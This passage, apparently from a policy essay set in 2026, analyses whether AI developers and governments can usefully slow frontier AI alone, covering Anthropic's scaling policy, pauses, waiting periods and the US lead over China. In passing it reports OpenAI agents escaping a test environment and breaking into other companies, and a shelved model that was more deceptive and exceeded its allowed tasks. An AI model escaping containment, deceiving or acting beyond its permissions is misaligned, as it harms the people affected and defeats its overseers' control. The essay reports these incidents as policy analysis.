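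This claim shows that money isn't enough only if safety research both needs strong models and takes a long time. If the research needed strong models but could go quickly, a developer could spend heavily as soon as each model was ready and lose little time. If it took years but worked just as well on weak models, funders could pay for it in advance. But if it needs a strong model and then many months of work, someone has to have that model and wait before building a stronger one.

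Amodei's evidence for both parts is mostly his own experience. That deserves some weight because he runs a company that can study the strongest models, but he also has an interest in the claim that a pause was pointless before his company took the lead and is valuable now. Weak models are also more useful than his comparison suggests, since the training in *Addition by Subtraction* improved truthfulness in models that run on an ordinary computer. Researchers still need frontier models to check whether such results carry over to them.

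Techniques like alignment pretraining are a better reason to think that some work takes time. They change the data used at the start of training, so fully testing them on a frontier model means training the model again. More chips can shorten that training, and researchers can run several versions at once, but they have to finish studying one version before they can use what they learned to design the next. If a programme has ten such stages of a month each, a larger budget allows more experiments at every stage, but the programme still takes ten months unless the money also shortens the stages.

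Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs only time is a compromise between the two views. If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, then

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5)

where a speed of 1 is what a laboratory achieves with 5 percent. To learn twice as fast, it needs 45 percent of its chips, nine times as many. One year at that level teaches it as much as two years at 5 percent, and either would cut the danger at every later stage to about 13 percent of what it would have been.

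Money can replace a year in this model, but it takes a lot of money, and a laboratory that puts 45 percent of its chips into safety has fewer left for customers and capability research. The same money would replace more time if safety research is mainly short of chips, and less if it is more like the ten-stage programme.

Probably only some AI safety work costs nothing but money. Governments can build laboratories for detecting viruses, develop ways to monitor chips and train safety researchers before the most dangerous models exist, and more spending would speed up much of this. But developers can't study how a particular new model behaves until they have the model. Money spent early could still reduce the delay after training, because a developer that already has good tests, secure buildings and experienced staff can start studying the model on the day training ends.

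## What AI developers and governments have done about slowing alone

When safety work can't start until the model it concerns exists, a developer must decide whether to hold the model back or keep up with its rivals. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy on this, in September 2023. It has since rewritten the policy and now promises less unless its rivals are careful too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

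Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If its models were about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

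The original promise made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would press the American government to regulate. Many readers still thought that Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and Williams and Freund note that the company failed to correct them.

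Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused, which means leakage could exceed 100 percent. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

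Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to build stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a leading state from stealing its model weights, regardless of what its rivals did. It now recommends these stronger safeguards to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

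Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't honour. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they also saw a loss, because a real pause would have been a believable signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted governments to act. Few people will react as strongly if Anthropic instead publicly reports that the risk is too high and carries on. This is a serious objection, since much of the value of pausing alone may lie in what it leads others to do.

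### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors. It defined a *highly capable* model as one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it loses its significant lead |
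| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to use a clear lead for safety work, and to be careful when everyone else is careful. It would give up relatively little by holding back in either case. It does not promise to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by waiting.

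That is probably the situation now. The leading American companies are so closely matched that Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. It would be at least as hard to get strong evidence that every competitor, including the Chinese ones, is safe.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, but it counters any reading of version 3.0 as ruling one out.

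The appendix became more relevant on 10 November, when Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. As Zinner explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Anthropic may therefore expect to have a highly capable model soon, but the policy would require it to delay only if it had clear evidence that its competitors would not have one soon too.

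### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice before it first called for a slowdown. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and Anthropic delayed general release until it had better safeguards against the models' use in cyberattacks. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026).

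In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could exploit software flaws nearly as well as Mythos. So defenders had Mythos for about four months before the public got it, and for about eight before a Chinese model came close. Anthropic's restraint couldn't have kept this capability from others for long.

The delay may still have done lasting good, because a flaw stays fixed once a software company repairs it. Giving defenders a few months' head start can therefore help a lot. However, the delay applied only to selling a finished model, not to building the next one.

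### Calls for everyone to slow down

In June Anthropic asked for a way to slow or pause AI development everywhere. The proposal, written by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, did not call for Anthropic to pause alone. According to Quartz, they argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without producing the wider public deliberation that the moment required. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

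The next month, OpenAI paused its model training on its own for a time, after its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the pause. This shows that a frontier developer can interrupt training without waiting for its rivals, at least after an accident of its own. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop to prevent an accident.

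More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international system for slowing AI. They said competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Many of the signatories were asking for limits on their own work, even though employees have an interest in their companies' success.

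In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for going beyond investment in safety: AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and the OpenAI incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

A week later, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited three people who said Anthropic was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had launched Astra on 3 September, and it already accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

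The story doesn't show that Anthropic sped anything up, though critics could fairly call the timing awkward. The sources said the company was considering a launch, and one said it was also evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Amodei had not promised to slow down alone.

Falling behind for a while did not ruin Anthropic. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, though Mowshowitz found this disappointing and thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by 10 November, and investors bought its new shares later that month. Some investors had told Reuters they expected the lead to change hands repeatedly. If they are right, a company can fall a few weeks behind without losing its place in the market, and the value of the lost position, V, is smaller than people imply when they call AI development a race.

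That may stop being true if AI does more of the work of building AI, since a small lead could then grow by itself. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement, and that it would not slow down alone, beyond giving evaluators access.

### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Anthropic went somewhat further than that reading of the filing implied. Amodei announced several steps that didn't depend on anyone else:

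- Anthropic had put off its next round of pretraining until January, at least six weeks later than planned. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow.
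- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better *misuse classifiers*, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work takes staff time, but it protects the company's lead as well as the public.

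Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate what the steps would achieve. Its median estimate in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that the delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

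Two or three days is about 6 percent of six weeks. The difference likely exists because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its researchers can keep improving existing models, and when pretraining begins in January they can use what they have learned since November.

The group expects more from waiting periods, provided that companies keep them up until AI reaches the milestones in this table.

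| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer period also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. The delay to white-collar automation is longer than the waiting period itself, presumably because a model that starts helping with research two weeks late also delays the next model, which then has its own wait.

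Amodei and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. If Anthropic's next model goes on sale six weeks late, its salespeople spend those six weeks selling an older product against competitors. But if the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, it hardly slows the approach of dangerous AI, and Anthropic gives up very little of its lead in capability. "Substantial" describes the commercial cost much better than the delay to dangerous AI.

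The benefit therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security could stop a thief from taking the next model, and better alignment could make that model less dangerous from its first day. The estimate that the danger is postponed by two or three days includes neither benefit. More than 100 technical employees are also moving to safety work, so the delay may help more than that estimate suggests, though outsiders can't yet judge the results.

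Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence against the view that shareholders will punish any company that slows down for safety. It covers only one morning's trading, and some buyers may have welcomed the better security or hoped that the law Amodei proposed would slow Anthropic's competitors.

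Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Protecting everyone from catastrophe may have been only part of the motive, as with NASA's asteroid budget.

### Checking what companies say

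StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by pausing. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

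Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions more reliably. In October Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to what employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published in November, shows how much that qualification can matter. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate safety reason, because speeding up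 rivals would increase leakage. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, about two months after Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

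### OpenAI's shelved model and the White House Accord

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

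OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited several weeks for an improved model. The delay showed restraint, since a competitor might have used those weeks to win them over. It was also ordinary quality control, because businesses don't want to buy an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Developers will probably hold back models with obvious faults even in a close race. It is harder to hold back a model that performs well for customers but carries a small chance of catastrophe.

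The day after that report, on 29 September, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

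These measures resemble pure spending, since teams and auditors cost money and take some staff time. None of them limits how quickly a company may improve its models. If an auditor found a problem that justified a delay, the company would still decide whether to delay. In November, Amodei asked Congress for two measures he thought were missing, a compulsory waiting period and government power to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

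The accord also makes OpenAI's dealings with its evaluators harder to explain. Amodei noted that the accord encouraged steps like Anthropic's across the industry, so OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, the government's encouragement, or both.

### How much delay each lead allows

A leader can't give up more time than its lead, and public estimates of the leads in AI are rough. The table compares four of these estimates with two delays: the six weeks that Anthropic chose, taken at face value, and the 3.5 to 5 months that might result from a 60-to-90-day waiting period.

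| Lead | Size | Method | Share used by six weeks | Share used by 3.5 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company over the next | A few months (3 in this calculation) | Amodei's judgment | 46% | More than all of it |
| American companies over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's judgment | 12–23% | 29–83% |
| The same, for exploiting software flaws | About 8 months | Time from Anthropic's first Mythos-class model to its statement about GLM-5.3 | 17% | 44–63% |
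| The United States over China | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgment, used in Gan's model | 23% | 58–83% |

The eight-month figure is based on dated events, but it is approximate. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only one skill. The true gap could be shorter, because the Chinese developer may have had GLM-5.3 for some time before Anthropic tested it. It could also be longer, because GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up.

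All the percentages depend on the follower keeping its old speed. If the follower slows down because it has less to copy, as in Gan's two-country model, the lead lasts longer.

A company that waits alone may lose its whole lead, but if the government made every American company wait, none would lose ground to the others. The country could then probably delay for a few months and still be ahead of China, though on a pessimistic estimate only one month of its lead would remain.

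The AI Futures Project thinks none of these leads is long enough. It doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align AI far more capable than people, so it thinks developers need many years to make the risk very small. On that view, the United States can't gain enough time by slowing alone and must reach an agreement with China. Amodei, however, wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the American lead provides a good part of the time needed.

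### Who should slow down first

Amodei argues against stopping alone because he thinks the danger depends on who builds AI and how. In his view, careful developers can make the risks very small, and authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He also thinks a successful company can improve the others by example. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

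A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a numerical argument against stopping. The commenter supposed that advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if any competitor does. By stopping, Anthropic would then raise the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent, which is 200 percent leakage. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on nobody else reacting. If the pause led governments to restrain the remaining companies, the 60 percent would no longer apply.

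Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's example can spread good practices but objects that, by pushing ahead, Anthropic also encourages others to build very powerful AI sooner. He doesn't think its safety standards are nearly high enough to compensate. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in front, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could fall to second place and keep some of its good influence, which weakens the case for staying ahead regardless of the consequences.

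The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. In September 1991, Bush cut tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev reciprocated eight days later.

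This plan's best feature is that it limits the loss. If China doesn't respond, the United States has given up some months of its lead and can start again. But it can't wait long, because in Gan's model a wait of about five months leaves too little lead for an agreement to hold. The plan also suits a government better than a company, since a company that paused would lose ground to its American competitors before diplomats had arranged a meeting.

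David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, responded more bluntly the day after Amodei's September essay, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He preferred that companies pay for the harm their products cause, under product liability, rather than have to seek approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

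Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down. In 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, all without an agreement. A company that says its product might cause a catastrophe can't blame the government for its own decision to build it. Sacks's view also protects the public from a company that exaggerates the danger to get rules that would hurt its competitors.

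But liability is a poor deterrent to the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $50 trillion of damage, and it can't be made to pay after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. The freedom to slow down alone also doesn't stop rivals from carrying on. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

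Other American politicians were more worried about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both remarks, citing Reuters. When asked about slowing down or tighter regulation, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

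Their best argument is that V may be enormous. If whoever leads in AI will also lead in weapons and intelligence, a government would be reckless to give up that position for a safety benefit it can't measure. This is a strong argument against an open-ended pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks or months, because the country would probably still be ahead afterwards. If American companies can regulate themselves, as Johnson thinks, some may also decide to accept a delay of that length.

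Chinese commentators doubted that the Americans meant to give up anything. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power and launching new models, and that their real aim was to keep dominating the market.

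Some evidence supports this interpretation, though the newspaper has a political interest in it. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei also asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He had described pacing as a way to gain time without losing the American lead. To Beijing, a proposal to slow both sides while denying China chips could easily look like a plan to keep America ahead.

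The danger could be real even if the motive is selfish, and some Chinese experts take it seriously. One told Chen that no winner could escape the risks of AI and that cooperation was the only way forward. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to cooperate a little. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Export controls both help and hurt an American government that wants to slow down first. They lengthen its lead, which makes it easier to pause without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to see the pause as a trick. The AI Futures Project's proposal partly avoids this problem by having the United States negotiate before it tries to slow China down. But the United States already restricts chip exports, so it would have to decide whether to offer to relax those restrictions in the talks, which would mean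 giving up some of the lead that lets it pause.
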